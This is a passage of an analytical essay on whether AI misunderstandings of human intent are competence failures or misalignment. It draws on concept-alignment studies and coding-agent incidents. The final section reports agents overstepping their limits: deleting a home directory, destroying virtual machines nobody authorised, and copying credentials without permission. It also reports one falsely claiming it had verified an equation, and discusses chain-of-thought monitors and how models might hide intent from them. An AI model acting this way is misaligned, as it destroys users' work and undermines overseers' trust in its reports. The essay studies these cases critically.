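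Mechergui and Sreedharan tried this on 25 standard planning problems, running each ten times. In 13 of the problems the robot asked no questions, because it could bring about everything the person expected. In one problem about planetary rovers it asked an average of 29 out of a possible 55 questions, and in problems about stacking blocks it asked nearly all the possible questions. The people were simulated, and their beliefs were copies of the robot's model with randomly chosen details removed. The robot knew exactly what those beliefs were.

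Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, extend this to people who write reward functions. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the supervisor confuses the two. The supervisor rewards the robot for pressing the supposedly safe switch, and the robot ends up in the unsafe state. No reward function gives the right result both in the supervisor's model and in reality, so looking for the "true" reward the supervisor had in mind doesn't help. The expectation behind the reward, that the robot will end up safe, still applies in reality. The example depends on the robot earning rewards only for actions and being unable to act after it arrives. If the supervisor could reward it for being in the safe state, the confusion about the switches would do no harm.

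The researchers compared their own method with a simplified version of inverse reward design in five kinds of grid world. Inverse reward design treats the reward a person wrote as a clue to a single true reward. Plans from the simplified version violated between 0.9 and 6 of the simulated person's expectations on average. The researchers' method asks which states the person wants the robot to reach or avoid, and never accepts a plan that violates an expectation. It needed between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average, and again had full access to the person's beliefs.

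Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, drop that last assumption. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum and expects to cross the river and see the city centre on the way. The tourist has never heard of the metro, so assumes every route includes both and doesn't mention them. The robot doesn't know exactly what the tourist believes, so it considers many possible models of those beliefs, finds the places that every route would have to pass through in each one, and asks about those it can't fit into its own plan. On small grids this took 2.0 to 3.3 questions, 22–41% fewer than asking about every such place. Tulli and colleagues plan to test the method with real users.

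### Who supplies the missing possibility?

A defender of Christiano's classification can point out that nothing in these studies changed the learner's motives. Each program improved because it got a better account of the person, as the apple buyer does when it learns about oranges. The people would also accept the explanation; H, for example, would agree that the trip to the café was for coffee.

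But in each case the program improved only after the researchers let it represent something about the person that it previously couldn't. Without that change, more mazes would have made the standard learner more confident in yellow, and more drives past the ice would not have taught the other learner about attention. The label "competence" fits if it includes the ability to consider new explanations for someone's behaviour, but not if it means only what a system gains from more data and better calculation.

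Some programs now do part of this work. *AutoToM* (2025) proposes a model of which beliefs, goals and observations matter for understanding a person, revises it repeatedly, and then uses the revised model to make its inferences. If such systems could reliably find the missing possibilities, we would have good reason to treat these misreadings as ordinary gaps in competence.

The ability to attribute false beliefs also carries a risk. If A can explain H's walk by ignorance, it can explain H's objections the same way, and may carry on despite them because it thinks H would agree if properly informed. In the café case, A can check its explanation by telling H that the café has closed. If H sets off in the same direction anyway, A should give up the theory that H wanted coffee there.

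In all these experiments, the observer already had every concept that the person was using. Reddy and colleagues chose the players' physics from settings of the real game. Alice's simplified map was the observer's map with the gaps filled in. Tulli and colleagues let the tourist be wrong about how places connect, but not about what the places are. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that watches someone to work out their mistaken beliefs about a household, and it assumes that the person recognises objects as the robot does. These cases are closer to a missing fact than to the gardening AI's missing concept of a weed.

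These experiments reveal little about an AI with concepts that no person has. Mechergui and Sreedharan allow the robot's model to be more detailed than the person's, as long as a map assigns each of the robot's states to one of the person's. Whoever wrote such a map for the diamond maker would already have decided whether carbon-14 counts.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives an example in which an evaluator rates four pieces of code, one of which has a security flaw that the evaluator doesn't notice. The evaluator believes that none of the four has a flaw, so the ratings can't show whether the evaluator minds flaws. A learner could even conclude that the evaluator likes them. Adding a fifth piece of code, with a flaw the evaluator does notice, lets the learner work out the evaluator's preference, as long as the learner knows what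 the evaluator believed about each piece. But if no person can recognise a feature, there is no such fifth example. A would have to explain the feature first, and, as with carbon-14, the answer might then depend on how A explained it.

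## Image models that group objects differently from people

If misreadings come only from a lack of competence, they should become rarer as AI systems become more capable. Researchers can test something close to this for everyday objects by measuring how far models' concepts differ from people's and comparing weak models with strong ones. The usual test shows three pictures and asks which is the odd one out. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives examples. Shown a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models both pick the cake. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most image models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

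An image model turns each picture into a long list of numbers called a representation. Researchers treat these lists as arrows, and the closer two arrows are in direction, the more similar the two pictures are for the model. Among three pictures, the two most similar make a pair, and the third is the odd one out. Suppose the similarity is 0.62 for the fox and the starfish, 0.50 for the fox and the cat, and 0.41 for the starfish and the cat. The model then pairs the fox with the starfish, and the cat is the odd one out.

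Most of the human answers are about pictures from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object. Martin Hebart and colleagues gathered 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people. People often disagree about a triplet, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. Hebart's team showed each of 1,000 triplets to 25 people and estimated from the spread of answers that no method could predict more than about 67% of individual choices. Guessing gets 33%, so a score of 50% is halfway between guessing and the best possible result.

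### Better at naming, no closer to people

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, gave this test to a wide range of image models. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, was 0.099, so skill at naming accounted for about 1% of the variation in agreement with people. The number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network) made no difference. The models could do the task itself, since those that were better at naming scored higher when a fixed list of categories, rather than people's choices, determined the right answer.

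Training did affect how closely models matched people. Networks with the same design but different training objectives got clearly different scores, and models trained on pictures with captions, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, generally came closer to people. The researchers then fitted a linear adjustment to each model, stretching and rotating its representations to match people's choices as well as possible. The best adjusted models predicted 60–61.5% of choices on objects not used in the fitting. Models trained on captioned collections of 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures did about equally well, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the rest of the gap.

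The concepts of animals and food were easy to recover from the models' representations, while those of sports equipment and royal objects were hard. A crown and a throne look nothing alike, but a human institution connects them, much as a gardener's plan for the bed makes a poppy a weed. Models trained on captions or on the largest collection did much better with sports than the others, presumably because their data contained more of what people say about sports.

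These results count against a simple version of the competence view, in which a system comes to share people's concepts as it gets better at its task. A defender can reply that naming objects is the wrong skill to measure, and that a model that learns more about people will group things more as they do. That is plausible, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If "competence" includes sharing people's concepts, then every misreading is a lack of competence by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

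### Larger models that did worse

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, examined where image models and people disagree. They collected a new dataset, called Levels, of odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Some sets of three pictures showed two things of one kind and one of another, such as two dogs and a boat. Others showed three things of the same kind or three of quite different kinds.

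The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each model agreed with the majority of people. The three ViT models differ in size, and all learned to name the objects in ImageNet pictures. SigLIP learned from captioned pictures, and DINOv2 learned from unlabeled pictures.

| | Two of a kind and one other | Three different kinds | Three different kinds, after a linear adjustment | Three different kinds, after full retraining |
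|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, small | 92.2 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 67.1 |
| ViT, base | 88.7 | 36.1 | 41.0 | 67.7 |
| ViT, large | 93.7 | 35.5 | 41.8 | 68.6 |
| SigLIP | 82.0 | 46.9 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| DINOv2 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 68.6 |
| One person, compared with the others | 89.2 | 61.9 | | |

The large ViT told a dog from a boat more reliably than people agree with one another on the same task. When the images showed three different kinds of thing, it barely beat guessing and did slightly worse than the small ViT. Training it to name objects had taught it to separate categories sharply, but almost nothing about how they relate. The base ViT, for example, represented pictures of lizards as similar to pictures of some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background.

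The researchers then retrained the models. They first used the THINGS answers to fit a linear adjustment to a strong captioned model, so that it could stand in for people. This teacher then judged a huge number of new ImageNet triplets, and the other models learned to reproduce its judgments and its uncertainty. Afterwards, the models placed lizards near other animals, and all the models in the table agreed with the majority about 67–69% of the time.

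People's judgments accounted for only part of the gain. When the large ViT learned from the same teacher without the adjustment to match people's judgments, it still rose from 35.5% to 57.8%, about two thirds of its total gain. Much of what it lacked was therefore general knowledge that a better-trained model already had, which fits the description "competence failure". DINOv2's score, however, fell from 57.4% to 49.4% when it learned from the unadjusted teacher, and improved only when the training included information about people's judgments.

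The retrained models beat the 61.9% in the last row, but this doesn't mean they understand people better than people do. An individual's choices reflect personal tastes, which an average leaves out. A system that always gave the majority's answer would disagree with any one person on nearly four in ten of these triplets. If H is that person, A has to learn about H, because a better model of the majority won't be enough.

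### Models that answer in words

Researchers can ask current AI systems that combine vision with language which object is the odd one out. On the Levels triplets with three different kinds of object, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the majority 55.0% of the time. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 61.3% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which one person agrees with others. As far as the study reports, nobody had adjusted either model to match these judgments. This is the study's best evidence that the gap narrows as general ability grows, though it compares only two models.

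*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) made a larger comparison and found a less orderly pattern. It tested 45 models, 23 of them commercial systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One task measured how often a model gave people's most popular answer on 500 THINGS triplets. When people take the test again, their most popular answer is the same 86.3% of the time, and a model that always picks the same position can get 39%. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 56.2%, though stronger models have come out since.

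Ten of the commercial systems beat the best pure image model, so something about these systems helps. But newer or larger ones were not reliably closer to people. GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 scored 53%, 43%, 46%, 39% and 56%, each with a margin of error of about four points. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of the commercial systems, scored 55%. Anthropic's Claude Opus rose from 39% to 48% between versions 4.5 and 4.8, but if general ability drove the scores, OpenAI's shouldn't have fallen 14 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 and then recovered.

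The same study tested 45 models on naming objects from black silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those 34 were as consistent with people in which pictures they got wrong as people were with one another. Greater accuracy therefore didn't guarantee humanlike errors, though a model can have both.

Results from language models tested with words alone fit the competence prediction more closely. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models 35,000 questions each about which of two objects was more like a third, using 128 object names from THINGS. They built a map of each model's concepts from its answers and compared it with a map built from people's answers. Larger models tended to have more humanlike maps (a correlation of 0.45),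 as did models with higher scores on BigBenchHard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (0.74).

Model size didn't predict how humanlike a model's map was once the researchers took the models' other features into account. Instruction tuning, which is extra training on requests and good responses to them, was then the strongest predictor. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BigBenchHard, yet several open models with much lower scores had more humanlike maps. Studdiford and colleagues point out that these results are correlational. Instruction tuning might give a model new concepts or teach it to answer with concepts it already had, and the study can't show which.

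### Do capable learners end up with the same concepts?

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives some researchers a deeper reason to expect the differences to disappear. It makes three claims. First, most of the detail in a physical thing makes no difference at a distance, so a short summary is enough to predict its effects there. A pedestrian needs to know where a car is and how fast it is going, not what each piston is doing. Second, many kinds of learner will find roughly the same summaries, because those summaries help them predict things. Third, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about shared variables, discussed earlier with the diamond maker, is an attempt to make part of the hypothesis precise.

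Wentworth has estimated a roughly 70% chance that systems trained to predict will end up with a simple representation of human values. If the hypothesis is true, an AI picks up people's concepts just by learning about the world, and a misreading is a sign that it hasn't learned enough. Christiano would then be right to label the misreading a competence failure, and the label wouldn't obscure any misalignment.

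The odd-one-out results support the hypothesis for some concepts. Image models learned the concepts of animals and food without being trained to match human groupings. They had more trouble with royal objects, whose similarity depends on what people do with them. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the general claim that very different systems should settle on the same summaries. One critic complained that defenders readily agree that many systems use different abstractions, but don't count this as evidence against the hypothesis and turn to another part of it instead. *Natural Abstractions*, a long review that states the claims and proves several of the theorems, also criticises the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

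Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, offered measurements for a similar claim about neural networks, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a more basic reality. They found that as image models and language models grow, the two kinds measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways, although one is trained only on pictures and the other only on text. They suggested that all such models are approaching one statistical model of the world.

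Researchers can compare an image model with a language model using, for example, 1,024 captioned photographs. For each photograph, they find the ten others that the image model places nearest. They then find the ten captions that the language model places nearest to that photograph's caption, and count the matches. Unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours by chance (10 out of 1,023). Other measures compare the whole arrangement, including the distances between items that are far apart.

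Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that size can inflate these scores even when two models have nothing in common. Longer lists of numbers allow more accidental similarity. Depth also matters because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from. Two networks of 24 layers have 576 pairs, and two of 48 layers have 2,304. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, recalculated the best match many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffled data would usually produce.

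The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard measure of the whole arrangement. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place things.

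That conclusion is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the drop can come from applying the correction to the best match over all layers, so whether models converge on the whole arrangement is still open. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that agreement about a fixed number of nearest neighbours falls when the collection grows from 1,024 items to millions. Agreement holds steady if the neighbourhood is instead defined as the nearest 1% of items, but that means 10,000 neighbours in a collection of a million. The paper also found that the trend levels off for the newest language models.

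*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge overwhelming, but says there is no agreement on what they converge to. For H, what they converge to matters more than whether they converge. Most image models agreed with one another about the fox, the starfish and the cat, but disagreed with people. Sharing the nearest 1% of neighbours doesn't settle what the models converge to either, because a fox's nearest neighbours are presumably other foxes.

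Another objection is that today's models may agree because they learn from the same human material. *an ontology of representations limits of universality* argues that photographs, text and code show the world at a human scale, through human instruments and theories, and that other sources might lead to other concepts. This partly supports the competence view, since it gives us a reason to expect an AI that learns from what people produce to pick up people's concepts. But it gives no assurance about an AI that learns mainly from its own experiments, and the diamond maker went wrong after an experiment.

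### Predicting a grouping and acting on it

A can understand H correctly even if A's own concepts never come to match H's. Biologists put lobsters and clams on different branches of the animal kingdom, but a biologist sent out for shellfish will buy either, because she can predict how other people group sea creatures and uses their grouping when she shops for them. The debate about convergence often treats predicting people's groupings and using them as the same ability. An AI might have people's concepts internally, or be able to say what people would answer, and still act on a different grouping.

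SigLIP is a case of this kind in the table above. Its agreement with people on three different kinds of thing rose from 46.9% to 68.2% after a linear adjustment that left the network unchanged. The information about how people group things was already in its representations, but its own measure of similarity gave that information too little weight. The same adjustment raised the large ViT's agreement only from 35.5% to 41.8%, so that model seems to have lacked the information or held it in a form that a linear adjustment couldn't recover.

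A model's visual representations can also contain a grouping that its answers don't reflect. The representations of CLIP, an image model trained on captions, matched people's most popular answer on 49.8% of Athreya and Malladi's THINGS triplets. LLaVA-1.5, a chat model built on a CLIP image encoder, scored 32.2%, no better than guessing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a related gap in language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their representations were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The similarity didn't extend to the later steps that turn a representation into a decision. The paper compares this with mammals, whose early visual areas are much alike across species while the systems that plan and act are not.

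Some evidence suggests that image models perform better when they group objects more as people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave models one labelled picture per category and asked them to sort new pictures. This resembles H pointing at something and telling A to leave "things like that" alone. If H points at a lizard, the original base ViT may extend the instruction to a plant with similar colouring, while the retrained one is more likely to extend it to other animals. Retraining improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and picture collection. This gain was not guaranteed, because an earlier study from the same line of work, *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), had found a trade-off between matching people's choices and staying useful for other tasks.

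Which ability is missing matters for Christiano's classification. If A can't predict how H groups things, as with the large ViT, its error is a lack of competence, and it remains open whether ordinary progress will supply what it needs. If A can predict H's grouping but doesn't apply it, better prediction won't help. The assistant who talked H into apples and the vault's human simulator both predicted H very well. As with Burge's patient, A's response once someone explains the mistake shows whether it failed to apply what it knew or has the wrong aim.

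So even complete convergence between an AI's concepts and people's would support the competence label only if the AI uses those concepts when it carries out instructions. The odd-one-out studies can't show that it does, because their models only compare objects or sort pictures. None of the studies gives a model an instruction that it could carry out wrongly while knowing what H meant.

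## Coding agents that delete the wrong things, and how companies classify it

Some coding agents have destroyed work that their users wanted to keep. Two cases from 2026 involve GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model. In one, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, deleted a user's home directory, the folder that holds nearly all of a person's files. In the other, a user inside OpenAI allowed the model to delete three virtual machines (computers that exist only as software on a larger one), and it ran a destructive clean-up on three different ones. An OpenAI employee called deletions like the first an honest mistake, while the company's report lists the second as misaligned behaviour.

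### The home directory

The best-known victim was the technology investor Matt Shumer. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, dates his case to 10 July 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, he lost "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. His screenshot showed the agent running "rm -rf", a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash.

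OpenAI investigated a handful of such reports. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, said the deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to their computers and were running it without a sandbox (a barrier that confines an agent to certain files) or an automatic review of risky actions (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to redefine $HOME, a variable that holds the location of the home directory, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home directory in what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake."

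In an invented example, Anna's home directory is /Users/anna. Her coding agent needs somewhere to put temporary files, so it runs a command with $HOME set to /tmp/work. That setting lasts only for the one command, so when the agent later deletes $HOME to clean up, it deletes /Users/anna.

This looks like an execution error. Anna and the agent agree on what a temporary folder is, what a home directory is, and which one should be deleted. The agent lacks only the current value of $HOME, which it could have printed almost instantly without asking Anna.

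Anthropic's agents have made similar mistakes. In December 2025, Claude Code ran a command to delete three project folders, but the command accidentally ended with "~/", the shorthand for the home directory. Willison (2025) quotes Claude, after reading the log, identifying the stray characters and explaining that they stood for the user's entire home directory. This is good evidence that Claude knew what "~/" meant and failed to apply that knowledge. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports another case, which it attributes to a "variable collision".

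Sottiaux's phrase "honest mistake" is fair in that nothing suggests the agent meant to delete anyone's files. But a person who empties a folder without checking which one it is has also been careless. On Christiano's account, misjudging the risk is a lack of competence. Skipping a check that takes almost no effort, when the loss could be years of work, might also mean that the agent gives the user's files too little weight. "Honest mistake" would be too generous if the agent thoroughly checks things that affected its score in training, such as whether its code passes the tests, but barely checks the user's files.

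Other complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol from the same weeks may have had different causes. eWeek reports that a user named Kudish lost files after a subagent, a helper started by the main agent, received a wrong or incomplete path. The developer Bruno Lemos said the model had damaged a live database, and his screenshot showed a message from the model that it had "mistakenly" run destructive tests there. If the model mistook the live database for a test copy, it had a false belief about the world, and its plan would have been fine if that belief had been true.

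### Three machines the user did not name

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a case involving virtual machines that was found by monitoring real work inside the company. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete machines 1, 2 and 3. The model looked for those names in one namespace, a section of the system with its own list of names, and didn't find them. Without asking, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7, stopped programs running on them, and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved changes on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

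The user had given permission for three particular machines, and the agent acted as if it had permission for some three machines or other. The difference is one of scope, as with Quine's sloop:

- What the user allowed: for machines 1, 2 and 3, A may delete them.
- What A acted on: A may delete some three machines.

The agent may have chosen machines 5, 6 and 7 for any of several reasons. It may have thought that the user had the numbers wrong and meant these three. This would be a false belief about what the user was referring to, much like the mix-up over pagination, and a sentence from the user would have corrected it. But it would have been a poor inference, because the obvious step when a name is missing from one namespace is to look in another, and the running programs suggested that somebody was still using these machines. Alternatively, the agent may have decided that the user's real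 purpose was to free some capacity and that any three machines would do. Or it may have known that it had no permission for these machines and gone ahead to finish the job. The published summary gives the agent's actions but not its reasons for choosing those three.

OpenAI says that misaligned behaviour in coding work mostly occurs because the model is too eager to complete the task and reads its instructions too permissively. It assumes that it may do anything that nobody has "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

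If that is how the agent thinks, its concept of permission differs from the user's. Roughly, people take silence to permit what is expected and easy to undo, and to forbid much of the rest. An office assistant who has to correct a report may open related files without asking, but may not shred them. An agent that treats all silence as permission will behave as people expect through thousands of harmless steps, and will depart from their expectations only when a step is destructive or intrusive. In the same way, the rules for "carbon" gave the same answer for every mined diamond and differed only once A began to manufacture.

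In a similar case from the card, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep running a job that tracked objects in images. When the job couldn't read its files in the cloud, the model searched hidden stores of login credentials, copied some of them to another machine and restarted the job, although the user had never authorised it to move credentials.

The agent's response to the objection is weak evidence of good intentions, even though it stopped and admitted the possible loss. An objection is an explicit prohibition, so an agent that believed it could do anything not explicitly forbidden would also have stopped, then done something similar the next time nobody had forbidden it. A more informative test is whether the agent asks next time, when the names of the machines and the type of damage are different.

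Neither episode shows that the agent and its user had different models of computers. The home directory case doesn't involve a difference in concepts. The virtual machine case might involve different concepts of permission, but poor judgement seems the likelier explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol could presumably have answered correctly if asked whether permission to delete machine 1 covers machine 5. In that case, it could represent what the user meant but failed to act on it, much like the image model SigLIP with people's groupings. Behaviour alone can't show whether the poor judgement came from a bad aim.

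### How often it happens

OpenAI grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". The card's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without approval, disabling monitoring systems and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Severity 4 requires the behaviour to be part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI had not seen GPT-5.6 Sol behave this way, and only artificial tests of the monitor had ever triggered that grade.

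To compare models, OpenAI took the opening parts of real coding sessions by its staff and had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue them. Another model simulated the computer's responses, so no real files were at risk. A monitor then graded the final turn of each session. When GPT-5.6 Sol was asked which of two sessions was real, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time. A perfect simulation would be chosen 50% of the time.

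The new model took severity 3 actions more often than the old one, and monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI attributes part of the rise to greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings and says instructions to keep going can strengthen the effect. It describes the absolute rates as low but gives them only in a chart. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the card, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the rate of severity 3 circumvention of restrictions at 0.25% and considers that "kind of a lot".

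The monitor graded individual turns, though Mowshowitz treats this as a rate per task, and a long task can contain many turns. If every turn carried the same independent risk, a team whose agents took 400 turns a week would have a 63% chance of at least one such action each week. The sessions came from OpenAI's own staff, who often use the highest settings, so the figure may not apply elsewhere.

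The monitor decides whether behaviour is misaligned by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The card's approach is closer to Christiano's definition than to the studies that count any result the user rejects as misalignment, because it looks for evidence of what the model was trying to do. Mowshowitz objects that testing for bad intent will encourage models that hide it, or that are barely aware of what they are doing.

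The home directory deletion shows a simpler limitation of monitoring only an agent's reasoning. An agent about to make that mistake would presumably write that it was removing a temporary folder, so the monitor would find nothing wrong. The virtual machine deletions should be easier to catch. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol describes planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, which gives a monitor more information.

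The monitor's definition of misalignment also covers more than bad motives. OpenAI includes carelessness about destructive actions, so a sufficiently careless deletion of a home directory could count, even though Sottiaux called such deletions honest. The card also describes a much clearer case, which can be classified without a theory of concepts, in which GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew that it hadn't.

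### Four tests for the same errors

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, draws the line elsewhere. The version of 27 October 2025 has a category of risk called "misaligned goals", in which the assistant pursues the wrong objective. One possible cause is misunderstanding the task, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Malicious instructions hidden in a website are another. A separate category, "execution errors", covers an assistant that understands the task and makes a mistake in carrying it out, for example by giving the wrong dose of a medicine. (The remaining category is harmful instructions, where the trouble comes from doing what the user asked.)

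The user with the clean desktop and the user with the empty home directory both lost their files, but the Model Spec puts their cases in different categories. The first assistant had the wrong objective, while the second had the right objective and ran the wrong command. The virtual machine case belongs with the desktop case, whether the agent misread the permission or understood it and ignored it. An engineer can therefore classify the case without knowing the agent's motives, but the same category then covers both an assistant that would accept correction and one that would resist it. The Model Spec lists "misalignment" as only one of the causes of misaligned goals, so it uses the word in both a broad and a narrow sense.

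In an April 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish misalignment from mistakes by whether the AI knew it was acting against its developer's intent. By this test, deleting the home directory was a mistake. Deleting the virtual machines was misalignment only if the agent knew it wasn't supposed to substitute others. The agent knew the machines had different names, but it could have known that and still believed a substitute was welcome.

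OpenAI had published a more technical test in 2021, when Codex was a language model trained on public code and not yet an agent. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues considered a model that produces B when the user would prefer A. They called it "intent misaligned" only if it could produce A and could also tell when the user wanted A rather than B. An ability counted even if engineers had to bring it out by rewording the prompt, or by further training on far less data than the model had originally learned from.

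The researchers applied this test to buggy code. Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained examples with subtle bugs than when the examples were clean, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. Its results after clean examples showed that it could do better. The test also required that the model be able to detect an instruction to write correct code, and the researchers assumed that a little extra training would teach it to do so. They concluded that Codex was misaligned, and they found that the gap in code quality widened as the models grew. A model too weak to write the program would not have counted as misaligned.

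Read literally, the 2021 test classifies the deletion of the home directory, which Sottiaux called an honest mistake, as misalignment. GPT-5.6 Sol meets both conditions because it was able to delete the temporary folder instead, and it could surely tell a user who wants to lose a temporary folder from one who wants to lose everything. Chen and colleagues were interested in models that systematically do less than they could for the user, but their definition doesn't exclude occasional mistakes. They acknowledged that the definition had problems.

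In the table, "yes" means the error would count as misalignment under the classification that uses that question. The last column is for an AI that sincerely tries to help but cannot represent what the user means.

| Question | Home directory | Virtual machines | AI without the user's concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it pursuing the wrong objective? (*Model Spec*) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does its reasoning show careless or unauthorised action? (system card) | Perhaps not | Yes | Probably not |
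| Did it know it was acting against its developer's intent? (DeepMind) | No | Unclear | No |
| Could it have told what the user wanted, and done it? (2021 test) | Yes | Presumably | No |

Only the Model Spec classifies the AI in the last column as having misaligned goals. DeepMind's test classifies its error as a mistake, and the 2021 test classifies it as a lack of ability. The AI is also not misaligned by Christiano's definition, provided that it is trying to do what the user wants.

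The 2021 test has an advantage here because engineers must check separately whether a model could tell what the user wanted before they call it misaligned or excuse it. But a model can tell situations apart without having the user's concept. For example, the vault's human simulator can tell when H would say yes, but perhaps not when H would be wrong.

### What each remedy can reach

The classifications matter because they point to different remedies. The Model Spec addresses misaligned goals by telling the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions. For execution errors, it recommends limiting side effects, staying within bounds and expressing uncertainty. DeepMind's paper leaves mistakes to testing and ordinary safety engineering, and directs its own proposals for oversight, training and monitoring at misalignment. The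 2021 test suggests that a model that already has the ability it needs should be trained further to use it.

A hypothetical request shows how well these remedies work when the agent lacks the relevant concept. A manager asks an agent to delete the virtual machines left over from abandoned experiments. The agent's model records each machine's owner, cost and time since last use. Whether an experiment has been abandoned depends on the team's plans, which the agent doesn't represent. One machine has been idle for 60 days but holds the only copy of results the team needs next month. Another runs a nightly job that everyone has forgotten.

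A clarifying question would have prevented the mistake with machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent could have reported that the names were missing and asked whether to delete 5, 6 and 7 instead, and the user would have understood the question. Asking would not have saved Anna's files, because the agent had no doubt about what she wanted. With the abandoned experiments, the agent may well ask, "Shall I delete every machine that has been idle for 60 days?" The manager assumes that idle machines are the abandoned ones and says yes. The agent then destroys the results, even though its question was sensible and the manager answered honestly.

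Asking for confirmation just before an irreversible step works better, but its value depends on the wording. Anna will agree if Codex asks to delete the temporary folder, but she will refuse if it asks to delete /Users/anna. A confirmation therefore has to show what the command will do rather than the agent's description of it.

Likewise, a manager given a list of machines with their owners and contents can do the translation that the agent can't, and strike out the machine with the results even though the agent has no idea why. This is slow, since 400 machines at 15 seconds each would take 100 minutes. It also works only if the manager recognises what is on the list. A manager who no longer remembers what machine 6 was for is in the same position as H watching the vault's footage.

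OpenAI has to balance this against the nuisance of too many questions. GPT-5.6 follows a policy on when to seek confirmation, which developers can adjust, and the card includes a test for agents that ask for needless permission to avoid doing a task. Discussing the test of whether the model asks for confirmation before risky actions, Mowshowitz compared the model to an employee who checks 93% of the time, which "does not inspire confidence". OpenAI had previously added instructions to its models' prompts to reduce the risk of overwriting a user's work. It trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them, and the new model scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites.

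Some protections don't require the agent to understand the user. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), relaying a report by The Decoder, says that Codex now verifies the target of every deletion command before running it. OpenAI also closed a route by which full access could be switched on unintentionally. The deletion check compares one path with another, so it works whatever caused the agent's mistake. Backups also work regardless of the cause, and Kudish used his to recover his files.

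For the virtual machines, the equivalent would be a credential that works only on machines 1, 2 and 3. The system would then limit the agent to those machines, however loosely the agent read the user's permission. Someone would have to list the "abandoned experiments" before issuing such a credential for them. Keeping every deleted machine recoverable for 30 days would help more, as long as the team notices within that time that its results are gone.

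Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that OpenAI also added safety training against destructive behaviour, told Codex not to reuse system variables such as $HOME, and strengthened the automatic checks on dangerous deletions. Such training can make slips rarer and teach an agent to stop when a name is missing.

Retraining can also help diagnose the fault. If a modest amount of retraining stops an agent from substituting machines, and also makes it more careful with credentials and databases that weren't in the training examples, the agent probably already had the ordinary concept of permission. In that case, its earlier behaviour was misaligned by the 2021 test. If the agent learns only to leave virtual machines alone, it may have lacked the concept and learned a narrow rule instead, as the gardening AI did with poppies.

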